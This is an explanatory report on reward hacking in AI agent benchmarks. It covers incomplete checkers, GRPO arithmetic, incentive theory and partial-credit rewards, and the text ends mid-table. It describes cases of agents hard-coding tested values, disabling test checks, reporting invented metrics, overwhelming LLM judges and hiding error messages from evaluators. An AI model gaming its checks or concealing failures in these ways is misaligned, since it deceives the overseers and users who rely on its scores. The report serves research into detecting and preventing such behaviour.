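# Learning speed and reward hacking in agent benchmarks with incomplete success signals

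## What does a checker see of an agent's work, and what does it miss?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools. It runs commands, edits files or clicks through web pages, reads the results and chooses its next step. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks in software, on the web or at a terminal, each with an automatic way to score an attempt. The scoring usually covers only part of what the task's designer wanted, so an attempt can get full marks without doing the job. Developers also train agents on such scores, which strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Getting a high score by satisfying the scoring mechanism without doing the intended task is called *reward hacking*.

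According to NIST, the US standards agency, developers encountered reward hacking as they began using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for complex work such as software development. Evaluators now test models that may have learned such strategies during training, and often give them tools, such as code execution, that make new unintended solutions possible.

### One bug report, four requirements

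A constructed example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. An online shop has a program that exports each month's orders to a spreadsheet file, and someone files a bug report about it. The repaired export must:

1. include orders from the last day of the month;
2. leave out cancelled orders;
3. show amounts in foreign currencies with the right number of decimals;
4. produce a file with only a header row for a month without orders, where it now crashes.

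An agent receives the report and a copy of the shop's code. The *task* is the written instruction and the means of scoring it. The *environment* is what the agent can act on and what responds to its actions. Here it is the files and the command line, but in other tasks it may be a simulated website or database. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build such environments, use these terms in roughly this way, but they warn that the industry has no fixed usage. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task, which other writers call a "trial" or "trajectory".

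When the agent stops, a *checker* determines whether the rollout counts as a success. A checker can be a program, a suite of tests or a second language model acting as judge; many papers call it a verifier or a grader. In the example, it consists of three tests, all visible to the agent. Two check that the file includes orders from the last day of a month, one for 30 April and one for 31 December. The third checks that the file leaves out a cancelled order. Together, the tests cover two of the four requirements.

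The checker's score or pass/fail verdict is the *success signal*. For the shop, the checker could require all three tests to pass, or it could give *partial credit*, such as two thirds for passing two. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that both arrangements are common for code. *True success* means that the rollout did what the task's author intended, whether or not the checker can tell. For the shop, that means meeting all four requirements without breaking anything else.

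Real benchmark tasks have much the same structure. SWE-bench draws on resolved bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task has some tests that fail until the bug is fixed and others that check that existing features still work. The agent must pass both sets without seeing either, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Although hidden, these tests determine the agent's score. *Held-out tests*, in the stricter sense, are also hidden from the agent but play no part in its reward, so they can be used to check the checker's results independently.

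### Coverage, access and trust

The shop's success signal can be incomplete in three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

The most obvious gap is coverage. No test checks currencies or empty months, so a patch that ignores both still passes. The tests also leave a smaller gap in the first requirement, which applies to every month of every year, because they check only two dates. A patch tailored to those dates would pass the tests but fail in June. Adding tests narrows these gaps, but a finite set of tests rarely closes them all.

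Even if the shop writes good tests for all four requirements, a gap in *access* can remain, because the checker only runs one function in the final version of the code. The patch may have broken the invoicing module, which shares a date routine with the export, but the checker doesn't test that module. It also has no record of whether the agent worked out the repair or copied it from a later version of the code left in the project's history. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent that may tell the customer the flight is booked, when the outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. A checker that reads only the agent's closing message has no access to the database.

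A checker should not necessarily inspect everything an agent does. Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. It recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took in most cases. A checker that follows this advice will reject fewer good solutions, but it cannot tell from the product alone whether a solution was copied.

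The third gap is *trust*. The shop's tests run on the machine where the agent has been working. If the agent can edit the test files or the file that stores the results, it could have altered the evidence for the verdict. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past evaluation records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and found runs on SWE-bench Verified, a curated version of SWE-bench, in which models had disabled the checks inside tests. Such runs made up at least 0.2% of the logs.

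A single checker can have all three gaps. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to train a small prediction model and report three measures of its quality. The checker confirmed that the three measures were numbers and that a model file existed. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, passed by submitting invented numbers and an empty file. The checker did not test the prediction model's quality (coverage), did not load the file (access), and relied on numbers the agent reported (trust). Thaman caught the run by recomputing the results on data the agent could not access.

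*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, classifies errors differently from this report, by four sources: wrong reference answers, faulty extraction of the agent's answer, the checker itself, and access that lets the model alter the checker or its surroundings. This report calls the access problem "trust". The category of wrong reference answers is a useful addition, because a checker with full coverage and a secure machine still errs if its answer key is wrong.

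### Wrong passes and wrong rejections

A *false positive* is an attempt that the checker accepts even though it fails the task, and a *false negative* is an attempt that the checker rejects even though it does the task. If one of the shop's tests compared the exported file character by character with a stored copy, it would reject a correct export whose rows were in a different order.

A checker can reject a lot of correct work. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grading rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…" and some task descriptions were ambiguous. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, so the checker accounts for some of the 53-point rise but not necessarily all of it. OpenAI found a different cause in SWE-bench Verified, where the tests for one task import a helper function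 by a name that the bug report never mentions, so many valid repairs fail.

Error rates need care with the denominator. In this constructed example, the shop collects 100 rollouts and has an expert examine every one.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the task | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Did not do the task | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts, which here is 15 of 60, or 25%. The false-negative rate is the share of correct attempts that it rejects, here 4 of 40, or 10%. Youden's index, the rate of accepting correct work minus the rate of accepting wrong work, is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. Someone reading a leaderboard would probably want to know the share of passes that are wrong, which is 15 of 51, or 29%. That share depends on the agent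 as well as the checker. If the agent truly succeeded in 90 rollouts out of 100 and the two error rates stayed the same, only about 3% of passes would be wrong.

Gupta and Joshi divide a checker's errors into random errors, which occur regardless of what the output looks like, and *systematic errors*, which depend on a recognisable feature of the output, such as a format or a keyword. The distinction matters because an agent can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones.

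### Mistakes, exploits and memorised answers

Suppose three agents pass the shop's tests. The first fixes the dates and the cancelled orders but overlooks the empty month. The second hard-codes the two tested dates. The third meets all four requirements because its training data included the shop's actual fix.

The overlooked month is a false positive caused by an honest mistake, and nothing suggests that the agent was trying to fool the checker. The hard-coded dates are an *exploit*, a particular way of passing a checker without true success. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, set a demanding standard for drawing this line. They call something a violation only when the record shows a concrete mechanism for getting round the evaluation, that the agent knowingly chose it (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and that it affected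 the grade or was meant to. They call a pass "unearned" if it does not reflect the intended ability but this evidence is missing. Two of the researchers independently sorted 39 passing rollouts into legitimate passes, unearned passes and violations. They agreed on 31, and the same person was the harsher judge in all eight disagreements.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), a mathematical study of training on checker verdicts, does not distinguish honest mistakes from exploits and calls every accepted error a hack. NIST also leaves the model's intent out of its definition of cheating, reasoning that a measurement fails when a solution departs from what the evaluator meant to measure. Leaving out intent suits scoring and training, because an honest mistake and an exploit inflate a score equally, and a training algorithm that receives only the verdict rewards them equally.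 Intent is useful to someone repairing the benchmark, because an honest mistake usually calls for a better test, while an exploit may call for blocking access to a file or a network connection.

When an agent passes by reproducing a memorised repair, the patch works and the checker is right to accept it, but the score does not show that the agent can fix bugs it has never seen. OpenAI tested three leading models and found that each could reproduce either the original human repair or exact details of the problem text for certain SWE-bench Verified tasks. Memory can also help a model pass a faulty test. In one task, the tests require a parameter that the problem statement does not explicitly ask for, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled that parameter from the software's release history in its written reasoning.

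Looking up the repair during the rollout is a separate case. The code may work just as well, but the task author intended the agent to work out the repair itself. The lookup also leaves a trace that an evaluator can search for. Hamin and Edelman call this "solution contamination" and reserve "grader gaming" for solutions that exploit the scoring.

### How a verdict becomes training

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) is training in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic checker decides which attempts to reinforce. Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the term, describes a short, repeated cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions and adjusting the model towards the answers that the checker accepts. The team first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with *ground truth* rewards, but "verifiable" fit better because much of the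 work, especially code, has many correct solutions and no single true answer to compare them with.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a common algorithm for this. It scores each rollout against the other rollouts on the same task:

A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the checker's score for the rollout, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Rollouts with a positive A become more likely, and those with a negative A become less likely.

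In another constructed example, the agent tries the export task eight times and passes all three tests on two of those attempts. The scores are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each pass receives (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure receives (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. These values depend slightly on how the software computes the standard deviation, a choice that *OR Else* (2026) also highlights. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the square root gives +1.62 and −0.54.

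Suppose one of the two passing rollouts is a full repair and the other leaves the currency and empty-month faults in place. Both receive +1.73. A checker that tested all four requirements would have passed only the full repair, giving it +2.65 and each of the other seven rollouts −0.38. Because of the missing tests, training reinforces the half-finished patch instead of discouraging it, and reinforces the full repair less strongly.

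If all eight rollouts in a group pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the group's mean and the model learns nothing from them. For this reason, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which a model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. The need to score so many attempts largely explains the appeal of cheap checkers.

### One checker, two jobs

A good task typically costs $200 to $2,000 to build, according to estimates that Barber and Denain collected. A lab can train on the task, benchmark with it, or collect successful rollouts for another model to imitate. A flaw in the checker affects all of these uses. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduced a benchmark for agents in changing environments, reports that when its checker served as the training reward, the agent learned to produce output that overwhelmed the language model acting as judge, which then passed failed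 attempts. Adding a check on style stopped this exploit.

*Sample efficiency* is the amount an agent learns, or an evaluator finds out, per rollout or per verified label. Cheap checkers improve it in one sense, since the same budget buys far more verdicts. But a larger share of those verdicts is wrong, and collecting more does not lower that share. Anthropic describes program-based checkers as fast and cheap but brittle, judging models as more flexible but more expensive, and human experts as the standard of quality but expensive to use at scale. If an agent truly succeeds 40% of the time, ten thousand automatic verdicts from the constructed checker in the table would put its success rate at 51%, with a standard error of half a point. Twenty expert reviews would put it near 40%, with a standard error of 11 points. Both estimates can be off by about 11 points, but only the experts' error shrinks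 as more work is reviewed.

The same limit applies to training. Moya and colleagues prove that, with a fixed checker, the full record of an RLVR run looks statistically the same whether or not some of the accepted answers are wrong. The record holds attempts, verdicts and quantities computed from them, and changing which accepted answers are correct alters none of these. A monitor that relies on the record alone therefore cannot detect the errors, however long the run. An audit, meaning a reliable judgement of whether an accepted answer is correct, can detect them. The proof covers only monitors with no outside knowledge of the task, so it does not apply to a reviewer who uses such knowledge to recognise two hard-coded dates in the shop's code.

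## Why does an incomplete success signal reward exploiting the checker?

Economists have long studied this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, usually an employer, designs incentives for an agent, usually an employee, whose actions the principal can observe only imperfectly (*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, 2026). In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several parts, some easier to measure than others. Their core result was that agents shift effort away from the parts that are hard to measure. For example, a support worker paid per closed ticket has a reason to close tickets quickly but little reason to make sure the customer's problem is solved.

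### Effort follows the score

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this multitask model to AI agents. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among the parts of a task, and each part brings diminishing returns. The agent behaves as if it gave the parts these weights:

measured part: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured part: (1 − λ)w

Here w is the true value of the part, r is the reward the checker gives it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the score, rather than the intended goal, drives behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that whenever λ is above zero, unmeasured parts get less effort than in the best allocation (unless that allocation already gives them none) and the total value of the work falls.

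The online shop's export program has four requirements, and the checker tests two of them. In this constructed example, the agent has 100 units of effort, the quality of each part is the square root of the effort spent on it, and every w and r equals 1.

| λ | Effort per tested requirement | Effort per untested requirement | Quality of the tested pair | Quality of the whole repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
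| 0 | 25 | 25 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 12.6 | 19.0 |
| 0.9 | 49.5 | 0.5 | 14.1 | 15.5 |

The part that the checker measures improves from row to row while the repair as a whole gets worse.

Wang and Huang also propose a "distortion index", the ratio of a part's weight in the agent's behaviour to its true value, to predict before deployment what an agent will neglect. One of their corollaries wrongly states that a measured part gets too little effort whenever its reward is below its true value. If r drops to 0.9 in the middle row of the table, for example, each tested requirement still gets 39 units, above the ideal 25, because the untested requirements have lost even more weight.

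An agent neglects the untested parts of a job less when work on the tested parts makes them easier. In economics, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) summarises, two tasks are complements if effort on one makes the other easier, and substitutes if it makes the other harder. An agent that has to understand the export code to fix the dates will also find the currency fault easier to fix. Hard-coding a date doesn't require that understanding, so it doesn't help with the untested parts.

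Wang and Huang argue that adding tools makes the coverage problem worse. They assume that each tool adds one requirement and that a fixed share of tool pairs adds another: that the agent combine the two correctly. If every pair counts, 10 tools create 55 requirements and 40 tools create 820. A team that writes five checks per tool would cover 91% of the requirements with 10 tools and 24% with 40. This count treats trivial and vital interactions alike. Wang and Huang also did not test whether giving one model more tools changes its unscored work, which they leave to future research.

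Whether a single judge that reads the whole rollout could avoid these problems depends on which failures change its verdict. Wang and Huang think it could not, because one number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. This argument is weak because a single number can depend on every requirement. The shop's checker, for example, would return one verdict whether it tested two requirements or all four.

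### How much the neglected parts can lose

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and the robot keeps raising its score on that objective. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower that attribute a little, use the freed resources for an attribute in the objective, and score higher.

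They illustrate the model with a content-recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100, which creates the same trade-off as in the shop's table. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes it, overall value rises, levels off and then falls, eventually below its starting point. The same happens with any other pair. A trial that ended during the early rise would make the objective look sound.

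Another theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Loosely, changing the world further in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen with diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. Many coding tasks do not meet that last condition. An agent that works on a disposable copy of the shop's code can fail the two untested requirements and break some other features, but it can do no further damage. An agent with access to the live order database could do far more harm.

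Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two remedies. In the first, the robot has to leave the omitted attributes exactly as they were, so every gain in the objective is a real gain. SWE-bench applies this idea by testing that existing features still work, but the tests protect only the features they cover. In the second, the person revises the objective at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that matter most at that point. Improvement is then certain only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to the pace of the revisions. The person also has to know the state of all the attributes, including those the objective omits, which may be the hardest condition for a busy benchmark designer to meet.

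### When a partial measure is safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when it is safe to optimise a *proxy*, a stand-in for the true reward. They compare policies, which are complete rules for choosing actions, possibly at random. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, they are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

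In their example, a robot can either clean or leave alone each of three equally important rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Counting the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable. Roughly, a designer can leave details out as long as all of them together matter no more than any single detail that stays in. If the shop's four requirements are equally important and the checker gives credit for each one it tests, it would have to test at least three to satisfy this rule. With only two tested, fixing just the dates would outscore fixing both the currencies and the empty months.

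Even this reassurance fails when policies act at random. In another constructed case, the shop tests three of four requirements. One agent always fixes only a single tested requirement, for a score of 1 and a true value of 1. Another always fixes the untested requirement and fixes a tested one 90% of the time. Its average true value is 1.9, but the checker ranks it below the first agent because its average score is 0.9.

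Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same holds among policies that already score close to the proxy's maximum. The result is relevant to language models because they usually choose their outputs partly at random, but the proof assumes a finite set of situations and a reward that depends only on the current situation and the action taken.

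For a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies must differ in more than one respect. If they differ only in how much they do of one thing, any reward rises, falls or stays the same as that amount increases, so two rewards that both change with it must rank the policies in the same order or in opposite orders.

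The same paper extends the analysis from rewards to simulators. An agent trained on a mock website may learn behaviour that works better there than on the real site, even if the checker is flawless. Such reversals are essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies, and the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy for a finite list of policies do not guarantee a safe simulator.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their standard for hackability may be too strict. A reward counts as hackable even if the only policies it misranks are ones that training would never produce, such as a dishwashing agent that also solves climate change. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A proxy is hackable under this definition if it correlates with the true reward under some reference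 policy, such as the model before training, but the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. If the shop's agent met 1.5 requirements on average before training and the two tested ones afterwards, this definition would not count the result as hacking, because the agent met more requirements than before.

### Evaluators who see part of the work

An evaluator may know exactly what good work is and still see too little of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare attempts and training favours the kind they prefer. The evaluator in their model reads a log of the agent's work and has to guess the rest. Training then favours whatever looks best to the evaluator, and the gap between appearance and reality has two components:

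apparent performance = true performance + overestimation − underestimation

An agent can therefore look better without doing better work. Lang and colleagues define *deceptive inflation* as raising both the evaluator's average overestimate and the policy's apparent performance above those of the truly best policy. *Overjustification* is reducing the average underestimate at the expense of true performance. They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, a policy that looks best without being best must do one or both. This follows from the equation, because such a policy looks better than the best policy but performs worse, so its overestimation must be higher or its underestimation lower.

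In one of their examples, an agent has to install two software packages, and it can suppress error messages if the second installation fails. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the agent may have skipped it or hidden a failed installation. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the evaluator values a skipped installation at 0, a visible failure at −1 and a hidden failure at −2. If the evaluator thinks a silent log hides a failure with probability h, the log's expected value is −2h. When h is below 0.5, a silent log therefore scores higher than a visible error, and the evaluator rewards the agent for hiding failures.

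An evaluator's suspicion can also reward the wrong behavior. In a companion example, a successful installation produces no message by default, but the agent can turn on a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator takes silence as a sign that the agent skipped the work, the agent learns to produce the log anyway. This behavior is called overjustification.

Lang and colleagues simulated both examples. Hiding errors stopped being advantageous at exactly the point they had predicted, and the long-log results matched their predictions in all but four settings. They then adjusted the training to account for what the evaluator couldn't see. This led to the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had missed it, though they attribute one of the three to luck. In the remaining case, the agent kept hiding errors because the feedback didn't contain enough information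 to identify what the evaluator wanted.

The equation also applies to a pass/fail checker, with false positives as the overestimates and false negatives as the underestimates. The shop's 100 rollouts had 40 true successes, 15 false positives and 4 false negatives, which gives 40 + 15 − 4 = 51 passes. Training on the pass rate equally rewards one more true success, one more false positive or one fewer false negative. Even removing a false negative can waste effort, for example if the agent works to reproduce the row order of a stored file when no customer cares about that order.

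### A missing reward and a wrong one

Sometimes a checker returns nothing. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent that takes actions, moves between states and receives rewards. A *monitored* Markov decision process adds a monitor, a separate process that determines whether the agent observes each reward. Hidden rewards still count towards the agent's goal. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) gives the example of a plant-watering robot whose plants still need water when its owners are away and can't give approval.

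This line of work usually assumes a truthful monitor, which shows either the correct reward or a blank. A blank indicates that the agent has learned nothing about the value of its action. But a false positive, such as the shop's pass for a patch that ignores empty months, looks exactly like an earned pass.

Missing rewards can still mislead the many algorithms that explore by assuming an untried action is good until experience shows otherwise. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, describe a corridor with a small coin nearby, a large coin at the far end and a button that carries a penalty but makes the coins' rewards visible. An optimistic agent avoids the button because of the known penalty and keeps returning to the nearby coin without ever learning its value. Their algorithm periodically sends the agent to whatever it has tried least,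 even if that brings a penalty.

When some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does, no algorithm can guarantee the best policy, because several sets of rewards would fit everything the agent has observed. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by assuming the lowest possible value for any reward the agent has never seen. Since this pessimism could discourage exploration, the algorithm alternates between "observe" episodes, which encourage the agent to uncover unseen rewards, and "optimize" episodes, in which the agent acts on what it knows. The algorithm outperformed the method of Parisi and colleagues on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other five. However, the agent will permanently avoid an option whose outcome it cannot observe, even if that option is the best.

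Mohammedalamen and Bowling try to avoid that drawback by training a neural network to predict hidden rewards from visible ones. Their robot learned to water plants properly in both halves of a simulated room with feedback from only one half. But when they placed cacti, which it should not water, only in the unmonitored half, the robot watered them about as often as the other plants. To make it more careful, they trained 500 reward predictors and optimised for the most pessimistic among those sampled. The robot then watered some kinds of unfamiliar plants only a fifth as often, without neglecting the familiar ones.

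They also tested the simplest fix, which is to count a blank as zero. That robot never stopped asking for monitoring, even though each request carried a penalty, presumably because unobserved watering counted as zero reward. "Not checked" is therefore a more useful result for a benchmark designer than a zero or an unearned pass, because it leaves room for caution, a prediction or a human review. None of these algorithms protects against a false positive, because the agent receives a reward rather than a blank.

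### When the honest route pays

A checker with gaps does more harm when good work isn't the easiest way to pass, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that it often isn't. Under their "proxy compression hypothesis", a checker reduces a complicated goal to a simple score, so very different behaviours receive the same score, and training pushes the model towards those that are easier to produce.

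A hypothetical example shows what it takes to counteract the incentive to exploit the checker. A pass earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.02 for time or computing power. Solving the task honestly passes 60% of the time and takes 8 steps, while a shortcut passes 95% of the time and takes 2.

honest route: 0.60 − 8 × 0.02 = 0.44

shortcut: 0.95 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.91

Suppose a reviewer detects the shortcut with probability d and deducts a penalty P each time. The honest route wins only if 0.91 − dP is less than 0.44, so dP must exceed 0.47. With a penalty of 1, which wipes out the reward for a pass, the reviewer has to catch 47% of shortcuts. With a penalty of 5, just over 9% is enough. The threshold depends heavily on how good the agent is at the real task:

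| Honest success rate | Value of the honest route | dP must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.11 | 1.02 |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 0.84 | 0.07 |

An agent needs much less deterrence as it gets better at the job, but in this example even a perfect agent needs some, because the shortcut saves six steps. The incentive to take the shortcut is greatest on tasks the agent can hardly do. If the agent succeeds honestly 5% of the time, a penalty of 1 doesn't deter it even when the reviewer catches every shortcut.

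False alarms make the shortcut harder to deter. If the reviewer also penalises honest attempts with probability f, the condition becomes (d − f)P > 0.47, where d − f is the reviewer's Youden's index. With a penalty of 1, a reviewer who catches 50% of shortcuts and never penalises honest attempts deters the shortcut, but one who catches 60% and wrongly penalises 20% of honest attempts does not.

### From incentive to behaviour

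These calculations describe a perfect optimiser, and a real agent may never find the shortcut. Training methods such as GRPO can reinforce an exploit only if it appears in a rollout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot optimises its objective completely. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about how training proceeds, and they stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. They cite 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which training on deliberately imperfect rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theory suggests that most such settings contain an incentive to hack, but it does not predict in which of them hacking will occur.

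Wang and Huang's claim that reward hacking is inevitable needs a similar qualification. Their theory takes the strength of this tendency, λ, as given, but λ is not a fixed property of a model, and an evaluator has to estimate it by comparing the model's behaviour with and without evaluation. If λ is close to zero, the distortion exists but may be too small to matter. They also conjecture that beyond some level of ability an agent gains more from making its work hard to evaluate than from improving it, but they have only a partial proof.

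An agent may also identify a shortcut without taking it. During an ordinary benchmark run, the score does not change the model. Its behaviour reflects tendencies it acquired in earlier training, often with different checkers, so two models can respond differently to the same flawed checker. Experiments are needed to determine which tendencies training instils and how often current agents exploit a checker when they can.

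## How much faster do agents learn from partial credit, and what does it cost?

An agent trained on pass/fail scores learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail, and on hard tasks most groups do. Partial credit gives the failures different scores, so the agent can learn from them. In experiments, this often speeds up training, at least early on, but it can also steer the agent towards work that scores well without getting closer to a solution.

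### Rollouts without a signal

Suppose an agent succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a task and trains with GRPO in groups of eight. The chance that a group contains at least one success is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077

About 92 out of 100 such groups contain only failures, so about 740 of the 800 rollouts leave the model unchanged, though the developer still pays for them. The share of groups with at least one success rises to 28% with 32 rollouts per group and 72% with 128. An agent with a 10% success rate gets at least one success in 57% of groups of eight.

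Models can still learn when success is rare. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write programs in less common languages. Before training, the open model Qwen3 4B solved 0.09% of their Fortran problems, or 158 passes in roughly 170,000 attempts. If those passes had been spread evenly, only about 3% of the groups of 32 attempts would have contained one. The reward stayed at zero for the first several steps and then began to rise. Over the whole run, the model produced 11,400 passing programs, and its score on a separate Fortran benchmark rose from 0% to 15%. The reward was all-or-nothing throughout, and the only help was a paragraph of Fortran advice in the prompt, which the researchers removed for the benchmark.

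### Scoring an incomplete attempt

The simplest partial credit for code is the share of tests passed. Take a hypothetical group of eight attempts at the online shop's export bug, where two attempts pass two of the three tests, two pass one and four pass none. Pass/fail scoring gives all eight a zero. The share of tests passed has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.276, so GRPO assigns an advantage A of +1.51 to the attempts that pass two tests, +0.30 to those that pass one and −0.90 to those that pass none.

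Whether that helps depends on how the two highest-scoring rollouts earned their credit. For example, both may have hard-coded the tested dates, while one of the four lowest-scoring rollouts contains a sound general fix that crashes the export because of a misspelt variable name. Training would then reinforce the hard-coding and discourage the nearly correct fix.

A developer can also have a model score each step. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reward design and training methods, describes two ways to get the labels for such a model. People can mark each step as good or bad, which is expensive, or a program can continue from each step many times and count how often the result is correct. The survey cites a finding that the automatic labels are often worse than human ones.

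Other work in the survey traces much of the reward hacking under step-scoring models to summing the step scores, and reports far less of it when a step's value is the minimum of the rewards that follow. An agent can increase a sum by adding more steps that look good, but one bad step limits the minimum however many good ones surround it.

Yang and colleagues warn that each component added to a reward gives the model something else to exploit. Their example is a boat-racing game in which an agent received points for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

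### A bonus that cancels out

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add intermediate rewards without creating this kind of incentive. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), the designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a number for each state that estimates how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus:

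F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Nearly all language-model training uses γ = 1, according to Yang and colleagues, and the bonus is then just the change in potential. Over a rollout of n steps, the bonuses add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

When the bonuses over a rollout are added up, all the potentials in the middle cancel. If every end state has a potential of zero, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the rollout began. The bonus therefore changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. The potentials also cancel when γ is below 1, once each bonus is discounted. A boat that circles gains nothing from such a bonus when γ = 1, because each lap returns it to the potential it started from. Ng, Harada and Russell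 also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment.

For the shop, the potential could be the share of tests that the code currently passes. An agent that hard-codes both dates collects a bonus of 1/3 twice, then loses that 2/3 when it stops and the potential drops to zero. An agent whose code passes all three tests also ends with a net bonus of zero, but it receives 1 from the checker.

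Rewarding an agent for the share of tests it passes can change which policy is best, because the agent keeps the partial credit even when it fails the task. In a constructed example, one agent always passes exactly two of three tests, and another passes all three 60% of the time and none otherwise. Pass/fail scoring ranks the second agent higher, 0.60 to 0, while scoring by the share of tests passed ranks the first higher, 0.67 to 0.60. An agent that always passes every test earns the maximum under both rewards, but the two can rank agents differently when they fall short of that, as every agent in training does on hard tasks.

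Potential-based shaping doesn't add any signal in GRPO, though. All rollouts in a group start from the same state, so their bonuses have the same total, and subtracting the group's mean removes it, leaving a group of eight failures with nothing to learn from. The bonus can help algorithms that learn from rewards at individual steps, but when an algorithm scores only complete rollouts, any partial credit that separates one failure from another loses the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. That guarantee also doesn't correct the checker's wrong verdicts on complete attempts, because it preserves whichever policy scores highest under the checker.

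### Testing the share of tests passed

Experiments can show how much the missing guarantee matters in practice. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 3,521 programming-contest problems, changing only the reward between paired runs. Each run had 768 training steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, or nearly 800,000 rollouts in total. The main comparison used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO. They repeated it on the same model with RLOO, a related algorithm that subtracts the average score of the other rollouts but does not divide by the standard deviation.

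In the main setting, the share-of-tests reward was clearly ahead early in training, but its lead then faded. The table gives the final scores on 403 new problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, share of tests |
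|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
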